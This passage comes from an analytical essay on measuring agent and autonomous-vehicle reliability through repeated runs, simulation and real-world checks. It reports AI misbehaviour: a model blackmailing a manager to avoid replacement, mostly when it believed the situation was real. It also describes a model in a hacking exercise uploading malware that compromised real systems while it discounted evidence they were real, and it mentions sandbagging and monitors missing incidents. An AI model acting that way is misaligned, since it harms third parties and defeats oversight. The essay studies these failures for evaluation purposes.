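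GPT-5 would average at least two thirds on the tasks near its horizon on Rabanser and colleagues' consistency score, which is 1 for a task the model always passes or always fails. A single MTBF would describe few of these tasks well, because it would be too low for the ones GPT-5 always passes and too high for the ones it always fails.

Tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty, which also affects what a horizon means. Moss (2026) accounted for these differences in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*. He found that the 80% horizon changed by about a factor of ten depending on whether it described a task of typical difficulty for its length or an average over easy and hard tasks.

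### What repeated runs can prove

Repeated runs show how much an agent's chances vary from task to task. With some assumptions, they can also show how the hazard changes within a task. If an agent fails at a constant rate, it is as likely to pass a one-hour task twice in two runs as to pass a comparable two-hour task once, because it has to survive two hours either way. This holds even when tasks vary in difficulty. In the example with easy and hard work, both chances are 56%. If agents are more likely to pass the one-hour task twice than the two-hour task once, the second hour must be riskier than the first.

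Zhao applied this idea to METR's data. With the January 2026 suite, the median estimate corresponds to a k of about 1.5, which would mean a rising hazard. For nine of the ten most capable models, the 95% interval for k lay entirely above 1. But when Zhao used only tasks that people had completed under timed conditions, none of the ten had an interval entirely above 1. Errors in METR's estimates of task length, or differences between the two sets of tasks, could explain the change.

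The comparison also assumes that the first hour of a two-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task. Zhao tested this with chains of simple arithmetic, in which each step uses the previous result. The 24-step version of each chain was the first half of the 48-step version. The model Qwen3-8B attempted 100 chains eight times at each length. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in 573 of 800 when the task continued to 48.

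On gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, the gap was 32 percentage points in the same test with 48 and 96 steps. The longer lists of numbers in the prompt accounted for the largest part of the gap on both models. For Qwen3-8B, the longer lists added only 144 tokens, far less text than usually causes problems for a language model.

Long tasks can therefore be harder from the beginning, which may also explain a result in *Beyond pass@1*. The share of runs in which the model GLM-4.5 Air stopped before completing the first part of the task rose from 1% on the shortest tasks to 25% on the longest. The paper interprets this as a sign that errors lead to more errors, but an agent that fails at the first part has had little time for earlier mistakes to cause later ones. The first part of a long task may simply be larger or harder than that of a short task.

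Zhao's arithmetic runs show that the hazard can rise within a run. At a constant rate, the chance of completing all 48 steps would equal the chance that two separate runs both complete the first 24. In the first experiment, the chance of completing all 48 was about 50 percentage points lower than that. This test compares two points in runs of the same length, so it doesn't depend on whether longer tasks start out harder. It proves only that for some chains the hazard accumulates faster in the second half, and arithmetic is much simpler than most agent work.

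### Predicting long runs from short ones

If an agent fails ten of a thousand one-hour runs, its success rate is 99%. The table shows what this implies for longer tasks if the hazard falls (k = 0.6), stays constant, or rises (k = 1.5).

| Hazard during a run | 1 hour | 10 hours | 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falling | 99% | 96% | 85% |
| Constant | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| Rising | 99% | 73% | less than 0.01% |

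A tester who assumes a constant failure rate will be too optimistic about long tasks if errors lead to more errors. The tester will also be too optimistic if long tasks are harder from the start, even if the failure rate stays constant within each run. The tester will be too pessimistic if the main danger is misunderstanding the task at the beginning, or if the agent gets better at finding its mistakes as it works.

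A mixture of easy and hard tasks also makes the tester too pessimistic about the average long task. In the earlier example, the one-hour results suggested a 2% chance of success at ten hours, but the true chance was 90% for easy tasks and about 0.005% for hard ones. Because a good average doesn't help a user with a hard task, separate results for each kind of task would be far more useful than a better curve for the average.

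The controlled experiments suggest that assuming a constant failure rate is more likely to be too optimistic than too pessimistic, though they mostly used small or older models on artificial tasks. A company can check its own agent by adding full-length runs. In 29 ten-hour runs, it should expect about three failures if the failure rate is constant and eight if it rises as in the table. These runs add 290 hours to the thousand hours of short ones. A single successful 100-hour run would be strong evidence against such a steep rise.

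## How much time can simulation save?

A simulator can shorten a test by running faster than the real world, by running in many copies at once, or by making rare dangerous situations common. A quoted speed-up often combines these savings into one number, although they affect the cost differently.

Kalra and Paddock calculated that measuring a death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles of driving, or 352 million hours at 25 miles per hour. The table adds one saving at a time, for a simulator that can run ten times faster than real time on machines that cost $1 an hour.

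| Simulation | Machine hours | Wait | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One machine in real time | 352 million | 40,000 years | $352 million |
| Ten times faster | 35.2 million | 4,000 years | $35 million |
| The same speed on 10,000 machines | 35.2 million | 5 months | $35 million |
| The same, with 1,000 times fewer miles | 35,200 | 3.5 hours | $35,000 |

Running a simulation on more machines shortens the wait for results but doesn't lower the cost. A faster simulator does both, provided it doesn't need a more expensive machine. The number of test miles needed falls only if the simulator makes dangerous situations more common. None of this helps if simulated traffic behaves differently from real traffic.

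### Importance sampling

Importance sampling means simulating dangerous situations more often than they occur and weighting the results back to their true frequency. Let f(x) be the natural probability of a trip x, and let I(x) be 1 if the trip ends in a crash and 0 if it doesn't. The probability of a crash is

γ = Σ I(x) f(x)

Plain simulation draws n trips with their natural probabilities and uses the share that crash as its estimate of γ, the probability of a crash. The typical error, as a fraction of γ, is about 1/√(γn), so reducing it to r requires about 1/(γr²) trips.

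Now let the simulator draw trips with other probabilities, q(x). Multiplying and dividing by q(x) leaves the sum unchanged:

γ = Σ I(x) × [f(x)/q(x)] × q(x)

The tester can therefore draw trips from q, as long as each crash counts with the weight w(x) = f(x)/q(x). If the simulator makes a kind of trip 1,000 times as common, a crash on such a trip counts as a thousandth of a crash. The number of trips needed is then

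n = (E[I w²]/γ² − 1) / r²

where E is the average over the simulated trips.

Suppose a dangerous encounter, such as another car cutting in closely, happens once in 100,000 trips, and one encounter in ten ends in a crash. Then the crash probability γ is one in a million, and plain simulation needs 100 million trips to estimate it with a 10% error. If the simulator instead includes the encounter once in 100 trips, one trip in 1,000 ends in a crash, and each crash has a weight of 1/1,000. E[I w²] is then 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁶, or 10⁻⁹, which is 1,000 times γ². Dividing that ratio by r², which is 0.01, gives about 100,000 trips.

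| The simulator includes the encounter | Weight of a crash | Trips needed | Expected crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once in 100,000 trips, as in reality | 1 | 100 million | 100 |
| Once in 100 trips | 1/1,000 | 100,000 | 100 |
| In every trip | 1/100,000 | 900 | 90 |

In theory, a tester who simulated only the trips that crash, in their natural proportions, would need just one simulated trip. But *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios* (Zhao, Lam and colleagues, 2016) explains that choosing trips this way requires knowing γ, the number the test is supposed to find.

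### What must the tester know?

The weights are right only if the tester knows how often the encounter happens on real trips. If it happens once in 50,000 trips and the tester believes it happens once in 100,000, the estimated crash rate will be half the true rate, no matter how many simulations the tester runs.

Measuring the encounter's frequency to within 10% takes about 100 recorded encounters, or about ten million real trips. In this example, simulation cuts the real driving from 100 million trips to ten million. Ordinary cars with human drivers can record those trips. Engineers can also reuse the records for each new version of the software, unless the new version changes how other drivers behave around the car.

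The simulator must also be able to produce every kind of trip that can end in a crash. Suppose crashes without the dangerous encounter also happen once in ten million trips, which adds 10% to the true crash rate. A simulator that includes the encounter in every trip can never produce such a crash. One that includes it once in 100 trips could, but the chance of seeing one in 100,000 trips is only about 1%. If one appeared, it would have a weight of about 1 and make the estimated crash rate 11 times as high. A larger saving therefore depends more on the tester knowing which situations lead to crashes.

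### Accelerated driving tests

Zhao and colleagues applied importance sampling to cars that cut in front of a self-driving car. The data came from Ann Arbor, Michigan, where 98 instrumented cars had logged 403,581 lane changes by other vehicles. They used these records to model the other vehicle's speed, its distance and the time left before a collision. An automatic search then found a more dangerous mix of distances and times that would make the estimate converge quickly.

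The tested car was itself a computer model, with adaptive cruise control and automatic emergency braking. Measuring its crash rate to within 20%, at 80% confidence, took 4,020 simulated miles instead of 47.1 million, which is fewer by a factor of about 11,700. The factor was about 18,600 for injuries and 2,770 for conflicts, in which the car came too close to the other vehicle but didn't necessarily hit it.

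Much of this gain came from leaving out uneventful driving. For conflicts, importance sampling reduced the number of simulated lane changes from 5,900 to 364, or about 16-fold. The remaining factor of about 170 came from simulating only the lane changes, without the 7.6 miles of ordinary driving between risky ones. Skipping those miles is legitimate, but the simulation then gives a rate for only one kind of crash. A tester who wants the total crash rate needs a similar model for junctions, pedestrians and every other important danger.

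Whole traffic scenes are much harder to sample this way. Every nearby vehicle makes a decision many times a second, and the weight of a run is the product of the weights of all those decisions, so a few runs can have enormous weights and dominate the result. Feng, Sun and colleagues dealt with this in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023) by letting nearly all the traffic behave normally. A neural network chose when one nearby vehicle might make a dangerous move and how likely that move should be.

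Training such a network is difficult because most driving contains nothing dangerous to learn from. Feng and colleagues therefore removed more than 99% of the time steps from the training data and connected the critical moments that remained. According to Mcity, the University of Michigan's vehicle test centre, the deleted material consists of long spans when other drivers and pedestrians behave as expected.

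The next table shows how many tests they needed to measure a crash rate to within 30%.

| Setting | Natural traffic | Trained traffic | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 metres | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 kilometres | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
| Simulated roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 times |
| Real car on a highway track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 times |
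| Real car on an urban track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 times |

In the last two settings, a real car drove on an empty track while its software reacted to virtual traffic. These tests couldn't run faster than real time, so all the time saved came from making dangerous situations more common.

On the two-lane highway, the trained traffic made crashes about 20,000 times as common but reduced the number of tests needed only 2,100-fold. In the trip example, the two factors were the same because every crash had the same weight. Feng and colleagues' crashes had unequal weights, so their estimate needed about ten times as many crashes for the same precision.

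To check the weighting, they also simulated 234 million tests in natural traffic. The total crash rate and the types and severity of the crashes agreed with the weighted results, within the precision of the test. This is good evidence for the total rate but weaker for each type, since the natural tests contained only about 37 crashes. Nobody could check the larger reductions on the tracks in the same way, because that would take more than 20 million real test drives. The method varied only the road layout and the movement of other vehicles, not the weather.

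Engineers who want to fix faults may not need a crash rate. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) describes a method that searches a simulator for the most likely way a system can fail. Researchers first used it on aircraft collision-avoidance systems. For self-driving cars, *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) reports that deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error, found likelier failures than an older search method and was more efficient.

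Such searches help with the problem Butler and Finelli described, in which the last faults show up too rarely to find by waiting. But *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Corso, Du and colleagues, 2019) reports that the searches often return failures no car could avoid, or the same type of failure repeatedly. Adding knowledge about driving to the search produced a wider range of failures. Even a long list of failures doesn't give a failure rate, because nobody knows how many others the search has missed.

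### Learned simulators

Waymo calls simulation one of the three pillars of its approach to safety. By February 2026, its software had driven billions of miles in simulation and nearly 200 million real miles without a human driver. That month, Waymo (2026) introduced the Waymo World Model, a simulator that generates what a car's cameras and lidar (a laser distance sensor) would detect. Waymo built it on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model trained on a very large collection of videos.

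Engineers can change a scene by describing it in words, rearranging the road users or making the car drive differently. Methods that only reconstruct a recorded drive fail when the simulated car strays too far from the original route. The learned simulator can generate the missing views, and it can produce events that Waymo's cars have never recorded, such as a tornado or an elephant on the road.

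Genie's videos can show rare events but not how often they happen. A simulated tornado can expose a fault in the software, but to include the result in a crash rate, Waymo would need to know how often its cars meet tornadoes. Waymo's announcement gives no crash rate for its virtual miles.

Generating detailed sensor data also takes a lot of computing, especially for long scenes. Waymo has a version that needs less computing for these scenes, and describes one efficient version as "real-time". If a simulator runs no faster than real time, a billion miles at 25 miles per hour takes 40 million hours of simulation, and any time saved has to come from using more machines and choosing scenes better.

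### Why agents gain less

A tester can run an agent against real systems, a program that imitates them using its own database, or a language model that makes up the replies. *Towards General Agentic Intelligence via Environment Scaling* (2025) notes that imitation programs reply faster and more cheaply but usually take a lot of manual work to build.

Faster replies don't make the agent's own model any faster. If the model takes a share m of the running time and the environment becomes s times faster, the whole run becomes faster by a factor of

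1 / (m + (1 − m)/s)

When the model takes 80% of the time, even an instantaneous environment makes the run only 1/0.8, or 1.25, times faster.

The model's share of an agent's running time varies a lot. Yuan, Nayak and colleagues ran Claude Code with open models on five benchmarks and found that tools never took more than 29% of the time (*Agentic AI Workload Characterization*, 2026). *JS²* (2026) reports a wider range for web search and coding, and *OSWorld-Human* (2025) covers agents that operate a desktop computer. In *AgentCgroup* (2026), the model's share of coding time fell below half when the measurement included starting the agent and its container, the isolated workspace it runs in. Chang, Zhou and colleagues found that in five of ten applications, the parts other than the model took about as much time as it did, or more (*From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads*, 2026).

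| Work | Measured by | Model's share of time | Largest possible speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five agent benchmarks | Yuan and colleagues | 71–98% | 1.02 to 1.4 times |
| Web search | *JS²* | 60–72% | 1.4 to 1.7 times |
| Short coding tasks | *JS²* | 99.9% | almost none |
| Desktop tasks | *OSWorld-Human* | 76–96% | 1.04 to 1.3 times |
| Coding, including start-up | *AgentCgroup* | 40–45% | 2.2 to 2.5 times |
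| Desktop tasks | Chang and colleagues | less than 30% | at least 3.3 times |
| Machine-learning experiments | Chang and colleagues | about 10% | about 10 times |

The two desktop results come from different agents and models, so they can differ without contradicting each other. Chang and colleagues point out that the same application can seem limited by its model or by its tools, depending on how fast each runs. Slow environments will therefore matter more as models get faster. Simulation could save the most time in machine-learning experiments, but only if the simulator could predict an experiment's result without running it.

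The steps of a run also have to happen in order, because each command depends on the result of the last. If the model accounts for 80 hours of a 100-hour run, the run will take at least 80 hours even if the environment responds instantly, no matter how many copies run in parallel. In the earlier test of 299 eight-hour tasks, instant tools would cut the wait from two hours to about an hour and a half, but the model would still cost about $14,000.

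Testers of self-driving cars can avoid much of this time by starting a simulation just before a dangerous moment, since a few speeds and distances describe the situation well enough. This is harder with an AI agent six hours into a task, because it has changed files and read many documents, all of which can affect what it does next.

### Starting from recorded conversations

OpenAI has tried a similar shortcut using real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message and had a new model write the next response. They used the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in these responses to predict how often the new model would misbehave after release.

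Across 60 comparisons from three releases, the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and most predictions were within a factor of two to five. These predictions are useful, but far less precise than the 10% or 20% in the driving examples. For GPT-5.4, assuming that each rate would stay the same worked about as well as the simulation, which was better in only 11 of the 20 categories. The simulation was most useful where behaviour had changed, and was better in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

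Williams and colleagues also compared the simulation with tests that use prompts on which earlier models had misbehaved. These prompts make failures common, but nobody knows their correct weights. For categories of forbidden content whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the tests, which is hardly better than guessing.

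The simulation used a representative sample, so rare behaviour remained rare. A tester needs about 100,000 responses to have a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs in three responses per 100,000. Importance sampling could reduce this number if the developer knew which requests were riskier and how common they were. For example, if a tool is unavailable in one run in 1,000, a tester could make it unavailable in every second run and count each resulting failure as 1/500 of a failure.

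Each simulated case is also short because the model generates only the next response. In early experiments, OpenAI's researchers found no meaningful benefit from simulating several turns of a chat. Finding a failure that develops over hours of agent work would still require a longer simulation.

### How realistic are simulated tools and customers?

Simulated tools must respond correctly to an agent's mistakes as well as its successes. *MCP-Persona* (2026) compares simulated and real versions of 14 tools from Lark, a workplace app, using 25 successful and 25 failed interactions. A simulator given only the tools' documentation produced generic error messages. One based on recorded behaviour was much better at reproducing the specific codes and formats, which an agent often needs to recover from an error. A language model that simulates an environment must also keep track of what each action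 changes. *EnvSimBench* (2026) tests this with 400 examples from 167 environments.

A simulated customer can save much more time than a simulated tool, because people are slow. In a study described below, participants needed about nine minutes for each customer-service task. If the agent's model computed for one of those minutes, a simulated customer that replied instantly would make the run nine times faster. The 1.25-fold limit applies only when the model, rather than a person, takes most of the time. The simulated customer is usually another language model, which also takes time and money to run.

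The Brazilian bank Nubank uses simulated customers to choose between versions of its customer-service agents. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,000 real conversations with 250 simulated ones for each of four versions of an agent that handles card deliveries. The versions' scores in simulation correlated strongly with their scores in real use, but four versions are too few to show how reliable that correlation is.

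The live results are more convincing. Nubank screened 29 configurations of its successor agent in more than 16,000 simulated conversations and then tested the selected model with real customers. The share of sessions that customers completed without asking for a person rose by 8.8 percentage points. Simulation also made the cycle of development, screening and release 4.8 times faster. But Nubank uses the simulator only to find large differences between candidates and leaves small or unclear ones to live tests.

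Choosing the better agent is easier than measuring its failure rate. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave the same 165 airline and shopping tasks to 451 people and 31 simulated users. The agent succeeded on 63.6% of tasks with people and on up to 77.8% with simulated users. At that highest rate, its apparent failure rate falls from 36.4% to 22.2%, and its apparent MTBF rises from 2.7 tasks to 4.5.

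The simulated users made the agent's work easier by giving complete information early and rarely complaining. Short messages made up 29% of people's messages but 1% of GPT-4o's. When the researchers told one model to behave more like the people in the study, some of its habits became more human, but its overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

A tester can't correct for the simulation's error by subtracting a fixed amount, because the error varies with the simulator, the task and the user. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) kept the agent the same and changed only the model that played the customer. The agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%. With real American users, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks it never completed with simulated users, but only 39.0% of the time on tasks where its simulated success rate was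 60%. The simulated users were also a worse match for speakers of African American Vernacular English than for speakers of Standard American English.

### Combining simulated and real runs

A tester can correct for a simulator's errors by running some of the same tasks in reality. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) describes SureSim, a robotics method that combines many simulated runs with a few tasks run both in simulation and in reality. Under the standard formula for this kind of correction, if simulated runs are plentiful and the paired results have a correlation of ρ, the tester needs 1 − ρ² times as many real runs to match the precision of real runs alone. A correlation of 0.9 reduces the number of real runs by about four fifths, and a correlation of 0.5 reduces it by a quarter. In SureSim's own test with a low correlation, adding simulated runs did not improve on real runs alone.

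The correlation has to hold between individual runs. A simulator can rank several agents correctly without predicting which tasks each of them will fail. This correlation is hard to measure for a very reliable agent. If the agent fails one task in 1,000, there is a 90% chance that 100 paired runs will contain no real failure, in which case the tester will learn almost nothing about whether the simulator can predict one.

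## Which failures does simulation miss?

A simulator can produce a failure only if its builders, or the data they used, included the cause. Its estimate of how often a rare failure occurs is therefore only as accurate as its model of the causes. To check that model, a tester needs real examples of the failure, which the simulator was meant to replace.

### A cause that isn't in the simulator

In the earlier trip example, another car cuts in once in 100,000 trips and one cut-in in ten ends in a crash, so the simulator gives a crash rate of one in a million. Suppose a second cause, such as low sun blinding the car's cameras, leads to crashes just as often, but nobody has put it into the simulator. The true rate is then two in a million. Running more simulated trips makes the estimate more precise, but it will stay around one in a million because none of those trips include the second cause.

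It would take many real trips to reveal the second cause. Over ten million trips, the tester should expect ten crashes if the simulator is right and twenty if it misses half of them. A tester who rejects the simulator after 16 or more crashes has a 5% chance of rejecting a correct one and an 84% chance of rejecting one that misses half the crashes. The self-driving car has to drive these trips itself, and a new version of its software may need ten million more.

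Two other errors could make the true crash rate twice the simulated estimate. The encounter may happen more often in reality than in the simulation, or the simulated drivers, pedestrians and sensors may behave differently from real ones. The table shows roughly how much real evidence a tester needs to detect each error with the same confidence.

| Error in the simulator | Example | Real evidence needed |
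|---|---|---|
| Missing cause | Low sun causes as many crashes as cut-ins | 10 million trips by the self-driving car |
| Wrong frequency | Cut-ins happen once in 50,000 trips, not 100,000 | 1 million trips by any cars |
| Wrong reactions | One cut-in in five ends in a crash, not one in ten | 100 real cut-ins |

Errors in how often a simulator produces an encounter are the easiest to find, because ordinary cars can record the encounters. The car would need about ten million trips to meet 100 cut-ins by chance, but a tester can stage them on a track. Testers can stage only the causes they have thought of. Staging works well for testing sensors and brakes but less well for human behavior, because a hired driver may not cut in the way a careless one does.

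### Recalls at Cruise and Waymo

Cruise, General Motors' self-driving company, had driven about five million miles without a human driver by October 2023. On October 2, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. Its software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car was programmed to leave the traffic lane after a side impact.

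In its recall filing, Cruise estimated that a similar crash with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At those rates, five million miles of driving had a 5% to 39% chance of including one. Proving on the road that the repaired software does better would take 30 million to 300 million miles without such a crash.

Waymo's cars had driven more than 100 million miles without a driver when US regulators opened an investigation in October 2025. A video had shown one of them driving around a stopped school bus in Atlanta, which is illegal because children may be crossing. Waymo said its car had approached from an angle at which the bus's flashing lights and stop sign weren't visible. In December, it recalled the software on 3,067 cars. Austin's school district had counted at least 19 illegal passes since August, including five after Waymo said it had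 updated the software.

Waymo's cars drove past stopped school buses when they should have waited. Stopped school buses are common, so a shortage of miles doesn't explain this fault. The passes injured nobody, so they didn't show up in Waymo's crash rates. A simulator that counted only crashes could have missed them too.

Neither recall proves that the company's simulator left out the situation. The simulator may have included it but got a detail wrong, such as the angle of the bus, or engineers may have seen the fault and underestimated how often it would matter.

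### Models that recognize a test

A car's software reacts to simulated traffic as it would to real traffic, provided its sensors deliver the same signals. But an AI agent can detect signs that it is being tested, such as an invented company name or an unusually easy opportunity to misbehave, and act differently as a result.

In June 2025, Anthropic published an experiment in which Claude Opus 4 worked for a fictional company and could blackmail a manager to avoid being replaced. The model blackmailed the manager in 55.1% of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real, but in 6.5% of the runs where it wrote that it was being evaluated.

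A difference that large can hide a lack of progress. Suppose a model has these two rates and recognizes half of its tests, so testers measure a blackmail rate of 31%. If its successor has the same two rates but recognizes 90% of its tests, they will measure 11%. The new model will appear to blackmail about a third as often, even though both models would do so equally often in situations they believed were real.

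The experiment doesn't prove that recognizing the test caused the better behaviour. A model may write "this is a test" mostly in runs where it was already going to refuse, and it can also recognize a test without writing that it has. Developers now look for this problem. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), for example, covers evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance in its assessment of chemical and biological risks.

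### When the simulation was real

Models can also behave worse when they treat a situation as a test. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organizations' systems during hacking exercises. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. The incidents involved seven runs, each with 10 to 34 hours of active work.

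Claude Mythos 5 had to find a secret on a fictional company's computer. It uploaded a malicious software package to PyPI, the public repository for most Python software, for the company's simulated employee to install. Fifteen real systems installed it. One was a security vendor's scanner, which leaked credentials that the model used to enter the vendor's live database.

In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described the first three cases as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. The September assessment concluded that the models' reasoning was biased. When researchers showed each tool output from the incident on its own to separate copies of Mythos 5, the copies classified 79% of the outputs as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly identified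 such evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions.

The model's stated beliefs also had little effect on what it did next. The researchers restarted the run just before the model committed to the upload and added signs that the internet was real. The model then wrote that its target might be real in 88% of runs, up from about 11%, but it continued acting outside the exercise in about 45% of runs with or without those signs. Only an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package there, and in 22% of those runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

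A short test could have given a misleadingly good result. When the researchers reminded the model to stay within the exercise, it stopped 90% of the time if the reminder came immediately before its next action, but only 40% of the time if three more turns came in between.

Anthropic did not anticipate the incidents in its testing before release. The tests had never included a hacking exercise that showed mixed signs of being simulated and real and could not be solved within the permitted systems. In the terms used for the trip example, that combination was a missing cause.

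Anthropic has since built a replica of the Mythos 5 exercise. In the replica, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. These rates apply only to exercises with the same faults. To estimate the failure rate across all hacking exercises, Anthropic would also need to know how often those faults occur. If one in 10,000 exercises had them, a 30% chance of harm would mean about one failure in 33,000 exercises.

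The 30% figure is uncertain. In the replica, the newer models took harmful actions only after writing, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. On the real internet, they might be more careful, or they might dismiss the evidence that it is real, as Mythos 5 did.

Even counting the real incidents was difficult. Anthropic first had an AI agent search about 141,000 transcripts, but this search missed a group of runs that included the fourth incident. A wider scan covered 481 million transcripts, of which Claude reviewed 9.2 million, and found nothing else as serious. But some of Anthropic's newer monitors, which read a model's reasoning after a run, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they would have classified the targets as simulated based on that reasoning. A tester who checks a simulator against real records therefore also needs to know how many real failures are missing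 from those records.

### Clean tasks and real work

A benchmark is a kind of simulation, because it stands in for a job. One of the main researchers behind METR's time horizons says the benchmark tasks are easier than real work because they need no prior knowledge of a project, have well-defined goals, and are rarely messy. The researcher also warns that a set of tasks without enough variety could leave out the kind that an AI fails on in use. The benchmark would then lack a cause of failure, as the simulator did in the trip example.

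Making benchmarks more realistic is also hard because developers can train models on any task that a program can grade, and they do this on a large scale. The METR researcher argues that a benchmark will overestimate real performance unless its gradable tasks are more realistic than the ones AI companies use for training.

OpenAI has measured the real work its researchers give coding agents. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports how often the agents succeeded without anybody stepping in. The last column below shows what a METR-style curve with the slope from earlier examples would predict for an agent with a 40-hour horizon, which is about the level of the best recent models on METR's tasks.

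| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 | Prediction from a 40-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% | 90% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% | 84% |

On the shorter tasks, OpenAI's agents needed help or failed 54% of the time, more than five times as often as the curve predicts. The comparison is rough because OpenAI estimated how long the tasks would take people, its researchers used a range of models, and a run with human help doesn't count as an unassisted success even if the agent could have finished alone.

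In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that people had intervened at least once in more than half of agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months. An agent that succeeds with two corrections from an expert is useful, but a company planning to use it unsupervised should count that run as a failure.

Success rates also varied widely between kinds of work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives an unassisted success rate of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. A benchmark with the wrong mix of these two jobs would give the wrong average success rate even if each task were perfectly realistic. OpenAI's own trend has the same weakness, because its researchers may have changed the mix of work they delegated between March and October.

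Naam (2026) used the OpenAI data and similar figures from Google to argue, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what agents can do. He calculated horizons of about 12 minutes from OpenAI's real tasks and 9 minutes from Google's. He then converted the same models' scores on a general capability index into METR-style horizons at 80% success, which were 33 times as long as the OpenAI figure and 41 times as long as the Google figure. His index-based estimate for the best model on September 1 was 26.7 hours.

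Some real tasks may be impossible, an objection Naam also discusses. On the curve for an agent with a 40-hour horizon, the 80% horizon is about eight hours. If nobody could do 19% of the tasks, the agent would have to succeed on nearly all the others to reach 80%, and its 80% horizon would fall to about 15 minutes. Impossible tasks could therefore produce a 33-fold gap without any weakness in the agent. But they would lower its success on three-hour tasks only from 90% to about 73%, still far above the 46% that OpenAI measured. Agents probably fail more often on real work than on benchmark tasks of the same length, but by much less than a factor of 33.

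Google's experience also shows how much the work still depends on human judgement. In its report on Gemini 4 Argon, Google says that AI has automated some parts of AI research but has not significantly accelerated the process from end to end. *Optimizing a 200,000-line Python codebase overnight with Gemini 4 Argon* (Weale, Yang and Biernat, 2026) describes an 11-hour unattended run on a real Google project with nearly 17,000 automated tests. Two of the model's optimizations shipped and cut the time to prepare a long session by about 40%, but human reviewers rejected four others. A company that released all six without review would have shipped those four too.

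### Results that take weeks to arrive

Some failures become visible only after weeks or months. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes validation as a new bottleneck in science, because agents can propose ideas faster than researchers can check them. If each laboratory experiment takes two weeks and depends on the result of the last, ten experiments take 20 weeks, however quickly an agent plans them. A simulator could shorten this only if scientists already understood the process well enough to predict the results.

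A second difficulty is that shops in the same market are not independent tests. Suppose a company tests an agent that manages a shop's stock for a 90-day season. Running it in 299 shops at once would still take 90 days, and the shops would share the same weather, suppliers and economy, so one good season in all of them would be much weaker evidence than 299 separate seasons.

The company could test the agent in a few minutes by replaying last year's prices and sales, but recorded prices don't react to the agent's orders. This matters a great deal if the orders are large enough to move the market, though it matters little for a small shop. If many companies use the same agent, their combined orders may also move prices in ways that no past record contains.

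People can take weeks to react to an AI agent's mistake. A customer may accept poor advice today and close the account a month later. A simulated customer can do this in seconds, but the simulator's builders first have to learn how often real customers leave after poor advice, which means watching them for at least a month. That rate may also change as customers get used to dealing with an agent.

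### What simulation can still do

Simulation remains a cheap way to find faults, because a tester can check a simulated failure directly. If a simulated car turns into the path of a cyclist, engineers can recreate that one situation on a track and see whether the real car does the same.

After a real incident reveals a cause of failure that the simulator lacked, testers can add it and test every later version against it. Anthropic's pre-release testing now includes a misconfigured exercise with no permitted solution. Anthropic also ran its safeguards on the recorded incidents, without putting anyone else's systems at risk. The filter that blocks dangerous actions in Claude Code's automatic mode would have stopped two of the three main incidents, and the hacking safeguards on Claude Fable 5 would have stopped all three.

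Comparing versions is easier than measuring a rate, because many of the simulator's errors affect both versions. For the same reason, Anthropic trusts its comparisons between conditions more than absolute rates from a single AI grader. Its finding that Mythos 5 is worse than the newer models is also more convincing because Mythos 5 did worst in several different tests.

A ranking can still be wrong if an update changes something the simulator leaves out. The car in the earlier example has one crash per million trips from cut-ins and another from low sun, which the simulator doesn't model. If an update halves the crashes from cut-ins and leaves the others alone, the simulator will show a 50% improvement when the true one is 25%. It overstates the improvement but still ranks the new version correctly above the old one. If the update also doubles the crashes from low sun, the simulator will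 show the same 50% improvement, while the true rate rises from 2 to 2.5 per million. This kind of wrong ranking is more likely after retraining the whole driving model than after changing only the braking software.

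## Can a long task be tested in parts?

Testers can also try to shorten a test by decomposition, which means testing the parts of a task separately and calculating the reliability of the whole task from the results. How much this saves depends on whether the task fails when any one part fails, or only when several parts fail together.

### Ten steps at 99.9%

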